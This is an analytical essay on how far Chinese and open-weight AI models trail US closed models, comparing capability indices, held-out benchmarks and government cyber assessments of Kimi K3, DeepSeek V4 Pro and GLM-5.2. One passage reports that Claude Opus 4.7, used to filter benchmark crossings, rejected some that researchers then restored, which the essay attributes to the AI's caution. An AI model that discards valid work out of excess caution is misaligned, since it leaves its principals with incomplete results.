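On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its test results started an argument about whether Chinese developers had caught up with American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag in several ways.

| Calculation | Artificial Analysis index | ECI (estimated score) |
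|---|---|---|
| Bracket between neighbouring record models | 1.22 to 1.61 months | 4.37 to 5.29 months |
| Interpolated within the bracket | 1.48 months | 5.27 months |
| Distance between fitted trends | 2.89 months | 6.08 months |
| Forward-looking gap to Claude Mythos Preview | not calculated | about 11 months |

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3 a score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Claude Fable 5 60. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3 and Fable 5 37 days before, so the lag is between 1.22 and 1.61 months. GPT-5.6 Sol is the closed model with the closest score above K3's, but it doesn't count because it never held the record. Using its release date would have given a lag of seven days.

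K3 had no ECI score at the time, so Scaling01 estimated one from Epoch AI's first test results and Moonshot's own. The estimate was 155.53, with a 90% interval from 153.87 to 158.21. This put K3 just above GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. Those dates are 161 and 133 days before July 16, or 5.29 and 4.37 months. The interpolated lag is close to 5.29 months because K3's estimated score was almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex's score.

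The trend method gives a somewhat longer lag on both indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, the difference is large relative to the bracket, which suggests that K3 was ahead of the usual Chinese pace there. scaling01 leaves open whether K3 was an outlier or the start of faster progress. On the ECI, however, thezvi's *On Kimi K3* places K3 exactly on the Chinese trend, based on a score he calls preliminary and unofficial.

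#### Why the answers differ

Switching from one index to the other changes the interpolated lag by 3.8 months, while switching from interpolation to trend lines changes it by only 0.8 to 1.4 months. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 does well, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 took first place in a ranking of models that write web pages. K3 scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. Its lag was therefore zero in the web page ranking, but on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

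The ECI is a better measure of general ability because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. The shorter lag is still informative for a customer who mainly wants a programming agent.

The lag rises from about six months to 11 when it is measured forward instead of backward. Mythos Preview doesn't affect the backward-looking gap, because K3 scores far below it. For the forward-looking gap, Scaling01 put Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, converted from Anthropic's version of the index, and extended the Chinese trend until it reached that level on March 7, 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model released the same day, scored 149.94 in Epoch AI's May table, so Chinese developers had about 11 points to make up.

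The 90% interval for the lag is 8.7 to 14.4 months. It accounts for uncertainty in the Chinese trend but treats Mythos Preview's score as known, although scaling01's interval for that score is 158 to 166. The lag also depends on the trend line used. Moonshot's own trend, which rises by 13.8 points a year, would reach Mythos Preview's 161 after 8.6 months. At that rate, a Mythos score of 158 would shorten the lag by 2.6 months, and a score of 166 would lengthen it by 4.3.

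#### Would an official score change the result?

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a general ECI score for K3 since then. The newest overall lag on its *Open-weight models* page dates from May 2026, and an estimate from October covers only cybersecurity. The table below shows how an official score would affect the lag. It uses the closed models' scores from Epoch AI's May table and counts the lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high as K3.

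| K3's official ECI score | First closed model to reach it | Lag on July 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 153.46 to 154.19 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 11, 2025) | 7.1 months |
| 154.20 to 155.89 | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 5, 2026) | 5.3 months |
| 155.90 to 156.63 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19) | 4.8 months |
| 156.64 to 157.73 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5) | 4.4 months |
| 157.74 to 159.35 | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 23) | 2.8 months |

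Scaling01's 90% interval for K3's score extends from the first row to the last, so the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months. The bracket of 4.37 to 5.29 months is much narrower because it doesn't include the uncertainty in the scores. It also leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lies between the two models that scaling01 used in the May table. The last row would be 3.3 months if Mythos Preview counted as the first model to reach those scores.

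Before Epoch AI's first results arrived, scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.33, which would have put the lag at 2.8 months. The later estimate is better because it uses K3's actual results on several of the benchmarks in the ECI, but some of those results came from Moonshot.

The lag also depends on which dates are chosen. K3 was announced and became usable on July 16, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 27 as the deadline for releasing the model's parameters. Counting to July 27 adds 11 days to every backward-looking figure, which matters much more for a lag of five weeks than for one of five months. If the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used internally in February was already as capable as the one it announced, counting from February would lengthen the forward-looking gap from 11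 months to more than 12.

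## Public capability indices: open against closed, China against the United States, laboratory against laboratory

Since 2024, Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones have ranged from three months to about a year. It estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. All of these are release lags, and much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different periods, track different followers and use different rules for what counts as a match. The same tables of scores show that each leading company stayed ahead of the others for only weeks.

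### Open-weight against closed models

Ben Cottier, who led Epoch AI's 2024 report on open models, told TIME that the best of them were about a year behind closed models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the original GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. On individual benchmarks, Epoch AI found lags ranging from six months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 20 months on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam.

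When OpenAI released o1, the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, was 29 percentage points behind on a set of hard mathematics problems called MATH Level 5. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, came within two points of the best closed model on that test.

In October 2025 Epoch AI repeated the comparison on the ECI, covering January 2023 to October 2025. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, though the headline figure was three months. Epoch AI drew a line through each group's record scores and measured the time between the lines at each score. An open model counted as caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126.

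Llama 3.1 405B shows how much these choices matter. It was 16 months behind in the 2024 report, but on the ECI it was nearly level (128 against 130) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which Anthropic had released 33 days earlier. Both figures can be right because closed models had hardly improved on GPT-4 in the year after its release. An open model that reached GPT-4's level in mid-2024 did so long after GPT-4 came out, but was still close to the best model available.

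The October edition also warned, correctly, that the current gap probably looked too large because several strong open models did not yet have a score. In the October table, the best open model on the day OpenAI released GPT-5 was a version of DeepSeek-R1, 10.4 points behind. Epoch AI's May 2026 table includes a Chinese model from July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and puts it 4.2 points behind GPT-5. About 2.6 points of the change come from refitting the index, which raised DeepSeek-R1's score, and the rest comes from adding Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no score in October.

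The May 2026 edition put the gap between open and closed models at four months and 8 points for the period since January. Epoch AI described this as slightly larger than the October gap, but the difference is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind. Four months is well inside October's interval, and Epoch AI had switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days, so the May figure included the time followers spent between releases.

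The point gaps are even harder to compare across editions, because each refit can move every score except those of the two models that anchor the scale. OpenAI's o3 was 5.8 points below GPT-5 in October's table and 2.7 points below it in May's. A gap reported as 7 points in one edition and 8 in the next may therefore not have changed, or may even have narrowed.

| Edition | Leaders and followers | Period | What counts as a match | Average lag |
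|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Closed and open-weight | Up to 2024 | The same score on a single benchmark | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | Closed and open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | An ECI difference that is not significant | 3.5 months |
| Data to December 2025 | American and Chinese | Since 2023 | An ECI score within one point | 7 months |
| May 2026 | Closed and open-weight | January 1 to May 28, 2026 | A higher ECI score in at least 5% of refits | 4 months |
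| May 2026, stricter rule | Closed and open-weight | January 1 to May 28, 2026 | A higher estimated ECI score | 6 months |

The estimated lag differs when the group of followers or the test is narrower. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. In September 2026 it estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of IKEA furniture assembly, where AI scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. It has not published a newer estimate for general capability since the May edition.

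### How eight points can be four months

The May edition's 8-point gap and four-month lag are inconsistent because only the lag uses the lenient rule for a match. Frontier scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, four months is equivalent to 5 points, so the lenient rule shortens the lag by the equivalent of about 3 points. The stricter rule gives a lag of six months, equivalent to 7.5 points, which is close to the 8-point gap.

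The measured lag can depend heavily on what counts as a match. GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150. If a match requires an equal or higher score, GLM-5.1 had not matched GPT-5 and was eight months behind. If a shortfall of one point is acceptable, it had matched GPT-5, and its lag is 4.6 months, measured from the first model clearly ahead of it, Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 18, 2025. A difference of 0.06 points therefore changes the lag by more than three months, even though the interval around GLM-5.1's score runs from 147.6 to 157.1.

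Which figure to use depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know how soon a dangerous ability might be freely downloadable should plan on the generous rule's four months, because even an open model that only might have the ability is a problem. A claim that open models have caught up with a particular closed model should meet the stricter test.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Before April 2024 the frontier rose by about 8 points a year, so a follower 8 points behind would have been a year behind, a gap that now equals about six months. Part of the fall in the reported lag, from a year in the 2024 report to a few months in later editions, may therefore reflect faster leaders rather than a smaller gap in ability. We can't tell how large that part is, because the two sets of figures come from different tests.

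### China against the United States

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measured the gap by taking the best Chinese model on each day and counting back to the last day when the best American model was no more than one point ahead. It left out the first record-setting model from each country because those models were probably not at the true frontier.

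China took 14 months to match GPT-4. That gap, the largest for China, ended in May 2024, the month DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, so it appears to be the same event as October's example of a slow open-weight match.

Epoch AI remarks that the Chinese gap is very similar to the gap between open and closed models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Yet over nearly the same years, its average is seven months for the Chinese gap and 3.5 months for the open-weight gap. Some of the difference is due to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which brought the open-weight group level with the frontier in the summer of 2024 but did not affect China's average because it is an American model. Llama was counted as level when it was still about two points behind, so it would have failed the one-point test.

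The rest probably comes from averaging over days, which gives a lot of weight to China's long wait for a model as good as GPT-4. An average over score levels counts each level once, however long the match took.

By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did so on January 27, 2026, nine months after o3's release, scoring 148.2 to o3's 147.3. Under the one-point rule applied to the May 2026 table, the Chinese gap stayed between about four and a half and eight months from January to the end of May. That is close to the earlier average and gives no sign of a trend.

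The best open-weight model with an ECI score was Chinese throughout those five months. The four-month open-weight lag and this longer Chinese lag are therefore measured on nearly the same models on the same days, and most of the difference between them comes from the allowance for error.

### A second index

The Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to programming and agent tasks, shows a shorter lag and a clearer trend. yaroslavvb measured the gap for each of the 23 open models that set a new open-weight record. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which scored about as well as Claude 3 Opus had 9.8 months earlier. It has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. The smallest gap as of June 2026 was 2.2 months, between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K3 had an even smaller gap when it was released in July.

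The ECI shows no such improvement, and the two indices differ most at the starting point. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, DeepSeek-V3 scores 132.3, above the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below o1-preview. The first closed models to score higher came out on September 12, 2024, so its lag is 3.5 months, about a third of the lag on the other index.

The older figure on the Artificial Analysis index is probably less reliable, because early models score so low on its hard tests that a small difference in score can correspond to many months. The recent gaps don't have this problem. The evidence doesn't support a decline as steep as ten months to three, a trend that would soon put open models ahead if it continued.

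Recent lags on this index are also likely to be shorter than in Epoch AI's work, for two reasons. Epoch AI's daily average includes the wait between open releases, which yaroslavvb's gaps leave out. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which set the record for the smallest gap, also had no ECI score in May, so it could not shorten Epoch AI's average.

A model with a short backward-looking lag can still be much less capable than the best model. GLM-5.2 had a lag of only 3.4 months in June 2026, but it scored nine points lower than Claude Fable 5, the best closed model.

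### Laboratory against laboratory

GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

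Those seven weeks are how long a *model* stayed on top. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro beat its GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, the count of changes in the top model rose by one, although no rival had caught up. Measuring how long a company stays ahead requires combining successive leads by the same company.

The table below does this with dates and scores from Epoch AI's published tables. The last lead ends on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

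| Company | Model that took the lead | Date | Weeks until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 50.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 12.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 27.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 12.0 |
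| xAI | Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 14.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 13.7 |

In this reconstruction, the lead passed from one company to another 13 times, counting the changes by Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI also broke its own record four times, with o1, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro, for a total of 17 changes. Models held the lead for a median of 48 days. Both the total and the median agree with the published figures. Counted by company, the median of the 12 leads after GPT-4's is 72 days.

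Leads varied by company, and ten weeks was not typical of any of them. OpenAI's leads after GPT-4's lasted a median of 13 weeks, while Google's lasted about three. OpenAI held the record for about 70% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, which is hard to tell from a count of 17 changes.

#### Leads inside the margin of error

Several of these leads are very thin. Grok 4 passed o3 by 0.2 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each beat the previous record by 0.7. Claude Fable 5 took the lead by 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani. The uncertainty intervals around individual scores are several points wide. Some of the error affects all models alike, so these intervals overstate the doubt about which of two models is better, but a lead of a fraction of a point could easily be luck.

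Editions of the index differ on who was ahead. In the October 2025 edition, a June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than both o3 and Grok 4. On those scores, Google led for most of that summer and xAI never did. In the table with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro is two points above GPT-5.2, but in the May 2026 edition GPT-5.2 Pro is ahead. If the December order is right, Google's lead that winter lasted 11 weeks instead of three. The order may change again, because Epoch AI recently added seven benchmarks to the index.

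One remedy is to apply the China study's one-point tolerance, so that a company takes the lead only if it beats the leader's best model by more than one point. If Claude Fable 5 qualifies (its reported margin is exactly one point, after rounding), the number of lead changes falls from 13 to seven, and the median lead after OpenAI's first rises to about 15 weeks. The same releases therefore give a median of seven, ten or 15 weeks, depending on whether one counts models, companies or clear leads.

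#### Being overtaken and being matched

A lead ends when a rival scores higher, but a rival can match a model without ever taking the lead. The best example is Anthropic, which lost the lead to OpenAI in September 2024 and didn't regain it for 21 months, even though its models were never 21 months behind.

The table below gives release lags for five Anthropic models and one Meta model, none of which set a record. The strict lag starts at the release of the first rival model that scored at least as high, and the tolerant lag starts at the release of the first rival model that scored more than one point higher.

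| Model | Release | ECI | Strict lag | Tolerant lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 142.0 | 2.7 months (o1) | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 147.2 | 5.5 months (o3) | 1.7 months (GPT-5) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 149.9 | 3.6 months (GPT-5) | 0.2 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 155.3 | None (GPT-5.3-Codex came out the same day) | None |
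| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 8, 2026 | 155.1 | 2.0 months (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 1.6 months (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 156.2 | 1.8 months (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

The median lag is a little over two months by the strict rule and less than one month by the tolerant rule. Claude Opus 4.5 missed GPT-5's score by 0.1 points, so its lag falls from 3.6 months under the strict rule to six days under the tolerant one. These six are strong models from large companies, and a weaker set would show longer lags. Even so, the index puts the leading American companies much closer to one another than to the best open-weight developers, who were six months behind by a similarly strict rule. The index can't reliably distinguish a two-month lag between American companies from no lag.

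#### When companies choose to release

The technology analyst firm RedMonk (2026) writes that OpenAI tends to time its releases around Google's AI announcements to reduce their impact. The recorded dates are consistent with this. All three of Google's leads ended within about three weeks, each time with an OpenAI release, and GPT-5.4 Pro arrived 14 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.4 Pro came out two weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro, too soon for OpenAI to have developed it in response. If a fresh training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI assumes, OpenAI had a working model or was close to one before Google released its own. The two-week gap measures how quickly OpenAI could release a nearly finished product, not which company first had a model that good.

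Using announcement dates instead of release dates would also change the record. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. If the announced version was as good as the released one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led, and OpenAI's lead from September 2024 would have lasted 43 weeks instead of 28.

The record also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview. If scaling01's estimate of 161 is right, the model was better than both GPT-5.4 Pro and the later GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic was ahead nine weeks before Claude Fable 5 gave it the official lead. If the version in internal use in February was already as good, OpenAI never held the last lead the record gives it, which lasted nearly 14 weeks.

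## Held-out and government tests

Many of the benchmarks behind the public indices have public questions. A developer can train its model on those questions, or on thousands of similar ones, which raises the model's score faster than its general ability. If followers do this more than leaders, the indices make lags look too short. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more, and warns that its own index could understate how far behind they are.

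Held-out benchmarks are harder to train for because their questions are not public. They usually show longer lags than public benchmarks, as do some of government institutes' own tests. But secrecy probably doesn't explain all the extra months, because held-out tests also tend to use different kinds of tasks.

### Public and private benchmarks

The May 2026 threshold comparison of open and closed models described earlier covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It records about 110 crossings, each giving the lag at one score level. Open-weight models trailed closed models by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives almost the same result back to July 2024.

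The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The public and private groups share no benchmarks but show much the same pattern, which is some evidence that the pattern is real. The 110 crossings are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same two models can produce a crossing on every benchmark. R1 produced several crossings at once, so the low point may reflect one very good model rather than open-weight developers in general.

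The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also finds that the gap narrowed until January 2025. After that, the direction of change depended on the test. The institute put the lag at four months on the Artificial Analysis index but at up to eight months on METR's private tasks, which measure the length of job, in human working time, that a model can finish with a 50% success rate.

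The threshold comparison could overstate the private lag. Testers don't want to send secret questions to the developers of open-weight models, so they often rent the models from outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data. A faulty set-up at one of these companies can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Some of the private sets are also only partly private, and the known leaks favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed developers' systems whenever someone tests their models. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, they would seem to have reached a level earlier than they really did.

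The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, judge which crossings to drop because of untested models, then checked its judgements by hand. Every time they overruled it, they restored a crossing it had rejected. This makes the data less dependent on the AI's caution, but it also adds less certain crossings.

The public and private benchmarks also differ in who ran the tests. For four of the nine public benchmarks, the scores come largely from developers' own reports or outside submissions, often with different settings. Most of the private benchmarks have a single tester who runs every model in the same way. A developer that picks favourable settings can shorten its apparent lag without training on any test questions. Epoch AI ran three of the public benchmarks itself, and comparing only those three with the private ones would remove most of this problem but leave few crossings to average.

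The researchers suspect that the lag on real work is even longer than eight to ten months, because private benchmarks still consist of tasks that are easy to mark, and all developers train on tasks of that kind. The researchers call this speculation, and it can't be tested with the data.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

CAISI, a US government centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains soon after the model's release in April 2026. It found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

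| Domain | Benchmark | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
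| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came close on two more. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three, which include the suite's only held-out benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, and its owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, keeps the version used here mostly private. The third benchmark, on cybersecurity, is public, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from part of the test.

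#### What a deficit of 460 points means

CAISI combined these results with those from older benchmarks, using the item response formula, and gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so a difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12

If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance, or odds of about 12 to 1. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed a little more than half the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's true odds of solving a task are probably between 10 and 16 times V4 Pro's.

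The factor of 12 looks larger than the differences in the table because it applies to a single task, while a benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties. On the cybersecurity benchmark, for example, scores of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of only about five. Multiplying the odds by 12 hardly changes the success rate on tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, so those tasks add little to the difference in average scores.

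The eight-month gap is backward-looking, so it does not account for GPT-5.5, which came out at almost the same time as V4 Pro. Opus 4.6, an American model only 11 weeks older than GPT-5.5, scored 999. The difference between those two models' scores is more than half of V4 Pro's deficit to GPT-5.5. If the leading models keep improving at that speed, V4 Pro's successors may need more than eight months to reach GPT-5.5.

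#### Can a government grade its country's rivals?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and DeepSeek competes with American companies. That is a good reason to check whether CAISI's choices favoured the American models.

CAISI can defend how it ran the tests fairly well. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop results it didn't like. It ran V4 Pro on rented servers it controlled, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. It also controlled the budgets and the agent software, the program that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates therefore seems to come mostly from the choice of tests.

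The choice of tests is harder to defend completely. A tester that commits to a suite in advance can still pick subjects in which its own side is known to be strong, and the centre had already tested other Chinese models. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one set of contest mathematics, but got 40% to GPT-5's 74% on Cybench, a public set of hacking-contest problems. From those results, a tester could have guessed that adding cybersecurity would lengthen the lag and adding mathematics would shorten it.

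The weights also affect the result. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, which is a neutral rule, but its effect depends on how the subjects are divided. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning benchmark in the table, counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and well on all three mathematics benchmarks.

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench unless CAISI publishes the questions and gives up the benefit of keeping them secret. They can rerun the seven public benchmarks, but these exclude two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst, so a shorter lag on the public benchmarks would not show that CAISI was wrong.

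A better check is to compare CAISI's figure with those of testers outside the US government. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, close to CAISI's eight. The private benchmarks in the threshold comparison gave a lag of eight to ten months. The Artificial Analysis index is the outlier among the general measures, with V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. CAISI's figure is therefore at the long end of the plausible range, but there is little sign that national bias produced it.

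#### GLM-5.2 and the missing domain

In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The two models were released six months apart, which seems to show that Chinese developers had narrowed the leaders' advantage by more than two months since V4 Pro.

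The scores don't support such a clear improvement. Outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of V4 Pro on every benchmark, and it was slightly worse on PortBench (42% against 44%). It did better on the public cybersecurity benchmark (39% against 32%). The published results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning test, so some of the apparent gain may come from leaving out ARC-AGI-2 rather than from a better model. The two-month fall in the lag is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

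Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in programming, which would put it between 19 days and two months behind. CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. It also scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, so independent results were weaker than Z.ai claimed on both kinds of test.

### Cybersecurity

Government institutes test cybersecurity more closely than most other subjects, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders have roughly as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare before a skill that only closed models have today becomes available to anyone.

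UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. One of the two kinds of private test the institute used is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest, while eight require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

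The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must plan and carry out a long chain of steps by itself. UK AISI reports one 32-step range in detail and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs, with the same limit on how much text it could process.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
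|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| UK AISI, cyber range | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than about 7 months |
| UK AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |

The two governments agree closely on GLM-5.2, at least on shorter tasks. For both models, the lag is at least two months longer on the range than on the narrow tasks. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, since it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The number of steps completed also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't get past one difficult step or because it lost track of a long plan.

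The drop from 6–10 months to 4–7 seems to conflict with the threshold comparison, in which the gap has grown since early 2025. Both could be right, because cybersecurity is one subject among many and the threshold comparison came out before GLM-5.2. But the UK figure for 2026 is based on only two models, and UK AISI warns that it doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from February 2026, and in April those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute has measured.

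#### Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the company had released the model's parameters. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They reported how far behind K3 was in scores, but not in months.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 tasks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On the 32-step range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole range once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had finished it six and seven times.

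CAISI's earlier assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a rough estimate of the lag. In that assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Both scores are higher than K3's, so closed models had passed K3's level by late April at the latest, at least 2.8 months before Moonshot announced K3. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which was about level with Opus 4.6, a model 5.3 months older than K3. A lag of three to five months fits both comparisons.

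This is only an approximation, because the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in one assessment and 24% in the other. UK AISI and CAISI also based K3's overall cyber score on that single benchmark, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. Even so, a score less than half the leaders' is compatible with a lag of only a few months, because the leaders had improved so much since spring.

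#### A lag in ability or in access

The institutes compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and K3, with closed American models whose developers had switched off the outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This is the right comparison for measuring ability, but most people don't have permission to use the closed models without those filters. For them, the open-weight model may be the first to offer a skill, and the lag in access would then be zero or negative.

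Early access could also help to separate release lags from development lags. UK AISI sometimes tests models before their public release, and CAISI has scores for the unreleased Mythos Preview. Such tests can show that an ability existed by the test date, regardless of what the company later announces. However, UK AISI's trend charts place each model at its release date, so its published lags are still release lags.

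#### Epoch AI's cyber index

By October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI built an earlier version of the index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

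A lag of six to seven months is longer than Epoch AI's general average of four months, but close to the six months Epoch AI finds when it uses a stricter rule for what counts as a match. Open-weight developers may therefore not be unusually weak at cybersecurity.

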